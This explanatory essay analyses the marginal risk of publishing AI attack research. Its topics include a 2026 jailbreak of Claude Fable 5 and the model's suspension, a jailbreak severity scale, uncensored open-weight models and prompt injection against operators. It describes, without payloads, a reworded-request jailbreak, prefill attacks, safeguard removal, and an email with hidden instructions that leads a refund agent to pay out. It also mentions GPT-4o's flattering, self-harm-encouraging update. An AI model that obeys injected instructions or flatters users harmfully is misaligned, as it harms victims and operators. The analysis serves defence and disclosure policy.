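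The marginal risk of even a single release includes indirect effects. For example, a company that launches a model with weak safeguards might give its rivals a reason to weaken theirs.

### From models to attack papers

Williams and colleagues, like Alaga and Chen, wrote about model releases. Extending their arguments to attack papers takes some care, but the three conditions for misuse carry over well. An earlier attack shows that a new paper adds little only if misusers know of the earlier attack, can use it as easily as the new one, and would gain nothing from having both.

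Each condition can fail. Few criminals are likely to follow the research literature closely, so they could learn of a method that had been public for years from press coverage of a new paper. A newer attack released with code may not need the expertise that an older one does. Attacks can also build on each other. Cui and colleagues trained their attacker with ingredients from earlier papers, each of which may have looked harmless.

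A prompt injection has to work on the assistant the victim uses, so a paper that extends a known method to a second assistant may expose a new group of victims even if it contains almost no new science.

Krueger's point about the small number of model developers does not apply to attack papers, because there are far more of these papers than leading AI companies, and one paper's share of the total can be tiny. His point about small steps does apply, because researchers who divide one attack among three papers reduce the marginal risk of each without making anyone safer.

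The way small contributions combine also matters. Imagine that defeating a certain model's safeguards takes 100 hours of work, and that each new paper cuts the time by 10%. After ten papers it takes 35 hours, and after twenty it takes 12. Now suppose that everyone who wants to misuse the model gives up if the work takes more than 20 hours. The first fifteen papers bring the time down to 20.6 hours and cause no misuse. The sixteenth brings it down to 18.5. Measured against the literature at the time, the sixteenth paper is responsible for all the harm, though it contributed no more than the others and would have been harmless if it had come out first. (Real misusers vary in their patience, which would spread the harm over more papers.)

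These numbers don't include the developer's fixes. If each paper also led the developer to make changes that lengthened the work by 10%, each round would multiply the time by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and twenty papers would reduce it only to about 82 hours. With slightly better fixes, attacks would become harder overall. Attack papers therefore add to risk only when new attacks save attackers more time than the fixes add, and old copies of open-weight models may not get any fixes.

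The choice of baseline also affects estimates of a paper's benefits. If attackers can already learn everything they need from earlier work, developers can probably learn a good deal from it too. Researchers who measure a paper's harm relative to all previous attacks should measure its benefit the same way. A paper can still be valuable to defenders and nearly useless to attackers if, for example, it explains why a familiar attack works or measures how many models the attack affects. But if the main contribution is a higher attack success rate, that increase is what the paper adds to the published methods, and the age of its components is weak evidence about the risk.

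The premise that a technique is already public is therefore strong when the paper repeats a well-known attack that is equally easy to use and works on the same systems, but much weaker when only the technique's parts were public.

### Authors, venues and the field

If each author can truthfully say that one more paper adds little, someone else may have to take responsibility for the total. In the example with twenty papers, if one author withholds a paper, the time needed rises from 12.2 hours to 13.5. Both are below 20, so withholding it prevents no misuse. But if a conference persuaded ten of the authors to leave out whatever makes their attacks easy to use, the time would stay at 35 hours and the misusers in the example would give up.

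This is a good reason for venues, such as conferences and journals, to judge attack papers by a rule as well as case by case. A venue also sees many submissions and can compare them. But its influence is limited because researchers can post their work online without its approval. The rule changes only what authors do to get their papers accepted, and the venue should count both the misuse this prevents and the help that defenders lose.

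Researchers who publish attacks still have some responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies might similarly share liability when several models contribute to the same harm. The example applies less well to researchers, because a mine exposes its workers directly, whereas an attack paper does harm only if somebody else chooses to misuse it, and it may protect other people. But it shows why "it would have happened anyway" is a poor defence when everyone involved can use it.

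Authors can reasonably be asked to estimate what their paper adds to the best attack already available, in success rate and in effort saved, and to take easy steps to reduce it. They can't be expected to know the combined effect of hundreds of other papers. Funders, professional bodies and benchmark organisations are better placed to measure this, for example by testing every year how long a moderately skilled person with access to the published literature takes to defeat the safeguards of current models. If that time were falling quickly, venues would have grounds for a stricter rule even if every recent paper had looked harmless.

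Anthropic's rule about extra approval could also be adapted for papers. Researchers who want to publish, much like a company that wants to release a model, have an incentive to call an increase in risk small. When the main argument for publishing an attack in full is that it adds little to earlier work, reviewers could ask the authors to name that work and show that it already lets attackers do the same thing.

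## How much an attack gives the attacker: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Even a new, reliable and easy-to-use attack can do almost no harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is the third premise of the argument from accessibility. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether it was true of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models then on the market, and the model went offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

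The jailbreak used only text, but few disputes about marginal risk are as well documented. Jailbreaks that use altered images raise the same question of how much they add to what an attacker could already do.

### Why the strength of the model matters

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the best available alternative. For a particular task,

capability gain = success with the jailbroken model − success with the best alternative,

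or zero if the alternative is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong closed model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a free model with no safeguards can complete 20%. A jailbreak that frees the strong model completely gives an attacker 40 percentage points. A jailbreak of a weaker closed model that completes only 15% gives nothing, because the attacker would do better with the free one. Even the strong model's jailbreak gives nothing on tasks that both models always complete.

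Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced a benchmark for text jailbreaks, that the potential for misuse came mostly from jailbreaks of closed models. They reasoned that people could already download models without safeguards, but that those models were less capable than the leading closed ones.

They also found that a jailbreak can make a model less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose developer had trained away its refusals. Dolphin answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. If a jailbreak cut the strong model's success in the invented example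 from 60% to 40%, the capability gain would halve. A few of the 37 remained highly effective, though.

The benchmark can't measure capability gain, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. They did this so that other researchers could safely publish the models' answers. A perfect score shows that a jailbroken model will give useful help, but only with things that people could have looked up.

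Their comparison of open and closed models is also out of date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI can build complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but if they are right, hackers now have less to gain from jailbreaking a closed model than they did in 2024. This may not be true in other fields, such as biology.

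Attackers can also switch from one closed model to another. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For an attacker with $300 to spend, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore add only the capabilities that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lack.

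### The suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build attacks on them by itself. The company gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in important software. On 9 June, it released two models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, which was released to the public, had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners.

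Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Her article *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* says the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers reworded the request. They then turned its output into test scripts, partly by hand.

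Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On 12 June the government told Anthropic to withdraw both models. Accounts of the conversation conflict. A source at the company told Axios that officials allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon* (2026).

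That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that he lost access at 9:59 pm Washington time.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

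### What Anthropic and the government each claimed

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but according to Anthropic, every model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison, the company said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, which matters because a model that needs a jailbreak is a less readily available alternative.

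Outside experts largely agreed. Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work. Dozens of security professionals argued in an open letter that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, so this support was not entirely independent of the company. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, and said the colleagues who signed the letter had not. The signatories could still judge what other models do, since they used those models at work.

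The government's reasons are harder to establish, because most accounts come from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials also reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

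In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). A US official told reporters that the government had run its own tests. The same official said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers consider both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing.

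Much of the disagreement probably arose because Anthropic and officials were assessing different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. Officials seem to have worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely, which was far more than the jailbreak had produced. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

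A jailbreak that unlocks only routine help might show someone how to unlock more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 2% chance of leading to a jailbreak that does $50 million of extra harm. Its expected harm is then $1 million, even if nothing it has produced so far is useful to an attacker.

Anthropic had designed Fable 5's filters with this possibility in mind, so they block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

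But there was some reason to worry that the attack could be extended. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an earlier test of Fable 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic's comparison also has a weakness. The company described the flaws in the demonstration it first reviewed as relatively simple, and simple tasks can't show whether one model is stronger than another. A better test would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it gives are for the flaws in Amazon's report.

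The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's position that what the jailbreak had produced added little or nothing to what attackers already had. It doesn't show whether the technique could have led to something worse. The government may have had better evidence on that point, but it hasn't published any that would let outsiders judge.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security workers had already been joking about how much Fable 5 refused to do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the safeguards switched the writer to an older model when he asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

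To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that a million coding requests include 100 attempts at misuse, and that the new filter stops 99 of these but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would then block about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each harmful one it stops. This could be a good trade if each attempt would have unlocked something dangerous, but not if the 99 misusers could get the same help elsewhere. They might get it from Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable 5 blocks and, in Anthropic's tests, could identify the same flaws.

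Moussouris argued that any fix that worked would make the model worse at defence, because defenders need help repairing code and testing the repairs. Attackers can benefit from the same help, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a repair can show an attacker where the flaw was. But if a jailbreak adds nothing for attackers, neither publishing it nor blocking it changes how much harm they can do.

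### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
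|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
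| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential, or finding it takes months of specialist work | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak could therefore give experts valuable help but be very hard to use, or the reverse. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

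The sum of the scores determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists or a single output is dangerous enough by itself. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

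The scale adds its scores, while the formula N × s × m × h multiplies its terms. If each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(ab) = log a + log b. But a sum can stay positive when one score is zero, whereas a product can't, so the scale needs its special rule for jailbreaks with no capability gain.

Capability gain and breadth correspond roughly to h, the extra harm per misuser-month, and discoverability to s, the share of misusers who obtain the attack. The scale leaves out N, the number of would-be misusers. It has no axis for m, the number of months the attack keeps working, but assessors can count a slow fix as a reason to raise a level.

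Anthropic's test results would presumably put Amazon's jailbreak at CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. If the jailbreak had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, its capability gain could have been very high. With the scale, the two sides could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed a test of it that both accepted.

Who does the testing therefore matters. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other models and assess their severity. Three of CNAS's own four axes resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale will have little credibility if the companies that maintain it also make the models it rates.

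Resilient Cyber also points out that the scale doesn't account for where the model is used. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less serious than the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's infrastructure. The security industry had a similar problem with CVSS, its standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

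In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, so a wider industry version may be on the way (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, so assessors can't use it to rate a jailbreak that gets an image model to produce sexual pictures of a real person. They would need a different measure of capability gain, although the other three axes could stay much the same.

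### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and used it to discover the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, it does the same thing, but the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner now detects it.

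A jailbreak's score on capability gain can fall within months. In June 2026, a jailbreak that let Fable 5 build complete attacks would have let most attackers do far more than they could with any model they could freely use. By late September they could download GLM-5.3, so the same jailbreak would probably have scored lower. The score would have fallen because attackers had another way to do the same harm, not because the world had become safer.

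An assessment of capability gain therefore needs a date and a list of the alternatives the assessors tried. A 2024 claim that open models were too weak to replace a jailbroken closed one may have been right then, but it should be checked before anyone relies on it now.

### Why publicity raises the score but can lower the marginal risk

A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, which makes the jailbreak more severe. Researchers often say that their paper is harmless because the technique is already public, as Souly and colleagues did about their comparison of published jailbreaks. These positions are compatible because the scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is at a given time, while the researchers are talking about how much their paper changes that danger.

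Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people would misuse a jailbreak if they had it, and that it offers a real capability gain. While the researcher and the developer keep it confidential, 2% of these people find it themselves. After a paper describes it, the share rises to 50%. A second paper later tests the same jailbreak on more models, and another 1% learn of it.

| Stage | Discoverability score | Misusers who have the jailbreak | Change |
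|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Zero | 4 | |
| After the first paper | Full | 100 | +96 |
| After the second paper | Full | 102 | +2 |

If each misuser does $1,000 of extra harm a month, the monthly harm rises from $4,000 while the jailbreak is confidential to $100,000 after the first paper and $102,000 after the second. The jailbreak is about 25 times as dangerous when the second paper appears as it was when confidential, so the higher score is right. The second paper's claim that it added little is also correct. The first paper can't be defended in the same way, because it made the technique public.

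Their best defence would be that the jailbreak was easy to find anyway. The scale allows for this by giving the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public.

A developer who used the scale to set priorities would fix a public jailbreak before an equally powerful confidential one. That is reasonable only while the confidential one stays secret. In the example, the number of misusers could quickly rise from 4 to 100 if the jailbreak leaked, so it would be safer to prepare the fix for the level it would then reach on the scale.

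Amazon's technique became public in mid-June, when Moussouris described it on her company's website. If its capability gain was zero, it stayed at CJS-0 no matter how many people read about it. Even if the officials were right about the danger, readers had little opportunity to use the technique against Fable 5, which was offline at the time and came back with the new filter.

A paper about public techniques can still help attackers. Souly and colleagues tested 37 public jailbreaks and acknowledged that attackers could use the comparison to choose better ones. Most of the 37 worked poorly, so a ranking could save an attacker a good deal of trial and error.

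## Publishing attacks on open-weight models

The argument from accessibility is most convincing for jailbreaks of open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove its safeguards permanently. They can leave out any separate filters, and a little extra training can undo the refusals built into the weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

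Most misusers don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because other people share models whose safeguards have already been removed, usually called uncensored models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removal used to take time and deep expertise, but that a publicly available tool can now do it in a few minutes. On one cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended this tool. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the argument's prediction that people who want a jailbreak will settle for an uncensored model.

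Misusers may even prefer an uncensored model, because it needs fewer retries and, as Souly and colleagues found, the jailbreaks best at stopping refusals tended to make answers worse. For anyone who can run an uncensored copy of a model, a jailbreak of the same model therefore adds close to zero capability, however new or widely read about it is. For example, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 variants of the prefill attack and found it consistently effective against all the major open models. This finding is useful to developers, but it gives little to a misuser who can download the same models without safeguards.

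### How many uncensored models people share

Three studies have counted uncensored text models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 17,104 candidates and mapped which models and training datasets each one came from. They then trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known to have safeguards, reasoning that a model derived from an uncensored one, or trained on data without refusals, is probably uncensored too. The 84 flagged models they tested answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

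Sokhansanj used a simpler method, and counted text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". He tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied 80.0% of the time on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. (These figures are from the original article of October 2025. The journal published a two-page notice about it in January 2026.)

The most recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models published since January 2024. The company searched for keywords and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. It then had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results, and nobody checked those decisions by hand.

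| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Uncensored models | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Downloads | About 179 million | 43.1 million | Not counted |

A few accounts do most of the distribution. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five received 60.6%. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which are smaller versions that can run on ordinary computers. Removing the safeguards is spread across many more people. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 who had done it, 61% of whom had published only one model.

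### Why the counts differ

The studies' counts differ partly because most uncensored models are copies of other uncensored models. The lowest count, 3,471, excludes copies. If Lin and colleagues had also excluded compressed copies, their count would have fallen from 11,598 to about 2,950, which is fairly close to the 10a Labs figure. WYSU reports over 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That count covers only models made with one popular removal method, but it presumably includes copies.

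The studies also define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded about 20 million times. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads in their study, and most are well-known models in their original form. This probably explains much of the gap between 179 million and 43 million downloads. The narrower definition is better for measuring how often people remove safeguards, but the broader one is more useful for judging a jailbreak paper, because a model that never refused is as good a substitute as an altered one.

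Keyword searches can also pick up the wrong models. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to screen the candidates it found and rejected 30% of them. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", and he had no such step to remove models with safeguards, so his total may include some.

None of the figures measures how many people use uncensored models. One person may download a model many times, and the 43.1 million downloads Sokhansanj reports are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model with its safeguards intact. Still, the argument from accessibility depends only on many uncensored models being available, and all three studies found that they are.

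### Who can't simply remove the safeguards

The argument assumes someone who wants to misuse a model can run an uncensored one as capable as the one the jailbreak works on. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a company that hosts them. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers.

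A jailbreak of a large hosted model can therefore still make someone more capable if they can run only a much weaker uncensored model, even though the large model's weights are public. The gain disappears if someone hosts an uncensored version of the large model. That may happen soon, since 10a Labs describes one company, Venice.ai, that already sells access to uncensored models. Until then, a hosted open model is much like a closed one, because the host can filter requests and close accounts.

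Uncensored models, whose safeguards someone has tried to remove, still refuse some requests. In Sokhansanj's tests, they failed to comply with about one unsafe request in five, so a jailbreak might still help someone misuse them. The effect is probably small, because that person can try a different uncensored model.

### Papers that make removal easier

The argument that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway is a reasonable defence of a paper about a jailbreak, but a poor defence of a paper about a better way to remove safeguards, because such papers are part of the reason people can remove them.

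For example, the tool that WYSU describes automates a method that, according to Lin and colleagues, grew out of research on how models refuse requests. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people publishing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

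The tool accounted for slightly more than half of the new originals, or about 180 a month. The other 155 or so are still well above the earlier 89, so output was also growing for other reasons, such as the release of new models to modify. But the figures suggest that code that automates a known method can considerably increase how much people do, even when experts could already do the same by hand.

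The distinction will matter more if developers learn to build safeguards that are hard to remove. So far they have had limited success. One approach is "unlearning", which trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Researchers have reversed it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better, at least for some subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes studies in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. In one study, it took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering made little difference to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Filtering also does not seem to prevent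 simpler behaviour such as toxic language, and it may be poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that a model can still use dangerous information from a search tool or a user.

If a model never learned how to do something, neither a jailbreak nor removing its refusals can extract that ability, so publishing a jailbreak of such a model would be fairly safe. A paper on how to add the missing ability would be riskier if the resulting model were more capable than any uncensored model already in circulation, because it would give misusers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

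### Image generators and sexual abuse

The three counts mostly leave out image generators, which account for some of the clearest harm from open models. Sokhansanj excluded them because they are usually much smaller than text models, so people routinely modify them and run them on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

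*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) used descriptions and other data on Hugging Face and Civitai to identify almost 35,000 model variants that people had made to depict particular individuals without their consent. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Anyone with a good home computer can make such a variant. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, and many were openly meant for making sexual images.

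These variants can do things that a jailbreak can't. A jailbreak may stop an image generator from refusing requests, but it doesn't train the model to reproduce a private person's likeness. Some models can do that from an uploaded photograph without extra training. A paper about jailbreaking an open image generator would add little for people who already have a modified version, but one describing how to adapt a model to a particular person faster, or with fewer photographs, could cause harm even though these variants exist.

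A jailbreak paper can thus add very little risk even where the total harm is large. Withholding the paper would protect few victims. It would help them more if sites stopped hosting the variants, because Hawkins found most of these variants on Civitai.

### Attacks on people who run open models

The argument so far is about jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. It fails when the attacker targets someone else's copy of an open model, because removing the safeguards from their own copy doesn't change the victim's.

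A travel agency might run an assistant on an open-weight model that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A fraudster could then send an email with hidden instructions to refund a booking that nobody paid for. Whether this prompt injection works depends on how the agency's copy of the model responds, because an uncensored copy on the fraudster's own computer can't issue a refund.

Open weights do help the fraudster in another way, by allowing private practice on an identical model. This partly supports the claim that attackers can find the weakness themselves. But practice takes time and skill, and a paper with working code would reduce the need for both.

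Suppose an online marketplace uses an open multimodal model to check sellers' photographs for counterfeit medicines. A seller submits an adversarial image, a photograph altered so that the model mistakes the pills for sweets. The seller could download an uncensored model instead, but that would not help, because the marketplace's copy decides whether the listing appears. The same image may also get past other marketplaces that use the model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can make them all fail together.

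In both examples, the extra harm per misuser (h in the earlier formula) is the money or safety that victims lose, and the supply of uncensored models doesn't reduce it. A researcher who finds a prompt injection against an open model therefore can't defend publishing it by pointing to those models, as they could with a jailbreak, even if the two attacks look alike in the lab.

### Why nobody can fix every copy

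In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could have published a corrected version, but the existing copies would have kept working, and no developer knows everyone who has a copy.

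Many users have a modified copy of the developer's model, which someone may have compressed, combined with another model or trained for a special purpose. Correcting the original doesn't change these copies. 10a Labs found that uncensored originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually made by other people. Ordinary models presumably spread in a similar way. A fix reaches a product built on such a copy only if somebody makes a new copy from the corrected model and the product's operator installs it.

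Hosting sites can take models down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It is less of a barrier to determined ones. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models in their study on at least one of five other sites. One of the three accounts responsible for most of the compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 models, but 10a Labs says other copies remain in circulation. The developer of the removal tool is working to keep it available if sites take uncensored models down, according to the article by the US broadcaster NPR on WYSU's site.

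10a Labs concludes that removing individual originals barely reduces the supply. That seems likely, although the company did not measure the supply before and after a removal. Its data suggest that acting against a few large distributors would have more effect, at least until others took their place.

### What operators can still do

Organisations that run open models in their products can protect themselves without waiting for a fix. They can add one filter to catch hidden instructions in the input and another to check the output. They can limit what an assistant can do, so that the travel agency's assistant could look up bookings but would need an employee's approval for a refund. They can also switch to a corrected version or a different model.

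Someone who runs an open model to misuse it can leave these filters out, but an operator who is the target of an attack has every reason to keep them running. The same open model can therefore be impossible to protect against jailbreaks and reasonably easy to protect against a particular prompt injection.

Operators can do this only if they know about the attack, which is the best argument for publishing it. A closed model's developer can protect its customers without telling them anything. With an open model, nobody has a full list of the operators, so only a public warning can reach all of them, and attackers can read it too.

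Whether a warning helps depends on how many operators act on it. Suppose that A₀ attackers would have the attack without publication and A₁ would have it afterwards, and that each could attack any unprotected operator. If a share q of operators protect themselves after the warning, the exposure changes from A₀ to A₁(1 − q) for each operator who was originally at risk. Publication therefore reduces exposure if

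q > 1 − A₀/A₁.

With invented numbers, let 10 attackers find the weakness unaided:

| What the researcher publishes | Attackers who then have the attack | Share of operators who must protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A warning with advice on protection | 12 | 17% |
| A full description of the method | 25 | 60% |
| Working code | 50 | 80% |

A warning helps even if most operators ignore it, but publishing the code does more harm than good unless four out of five respond. That response rate seems optimistic for small businesses that may not remember which model their product uses. The example ignores the time operators need to react, which makes every row look slightly too favourable. It also assumes that operators learn nothing more from the code than from the warning. Some may need the code to test whether their product is vulnerable, but a researcher could give it to them on request.

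Publication would be easier to justify if the weakness were easier to find. If 20 attackers would find it unaided and 25 would have it after a full description, only 20% of operators would have to respond to offset the increase. As with closed models, attackers' ability to find a weakness themselves is mostly a reason to tell the people who can defend against it.

### What an embargo can achieve

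An embargo is an agreed delay between a private report and publication. For a closed model, it can end when the developer has fixed the weakness for everyone. The developer of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so an embargo that waited for a complete fix would never end.

Delaying publication of an ordinary jailbreak of an open-weight model achieves very little. It can give the developer a chance to train the next version to resist the attack, but people who want to misuse the model can keep the old version or download an uncensored one. The main reason to delay would be that the same jailbreak might also work on closed models.

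For a prompt injection or an adversarial image, a short embargo is more useful. The researcher can tell the developer, the large hosting companies and any major operators they can identify, so that filters are ready when the public warning comes out. Lin and colleagues did something similar with their list of uncensored models when they informed Hugging Face and the five other sites, two of which promised to improve their services. But once the operators who can be reached privately have had time to act, further delay leaves the others unaware of the attack and unprotected against it.

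The delay is most valuable before a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues describe how Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), whose staff helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A researcher who reports an attack before the weights are published can expect the developer to fix it everywhere, because the developer still has the only copy of the model.

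## Whether attacks built on open models work on closed ones

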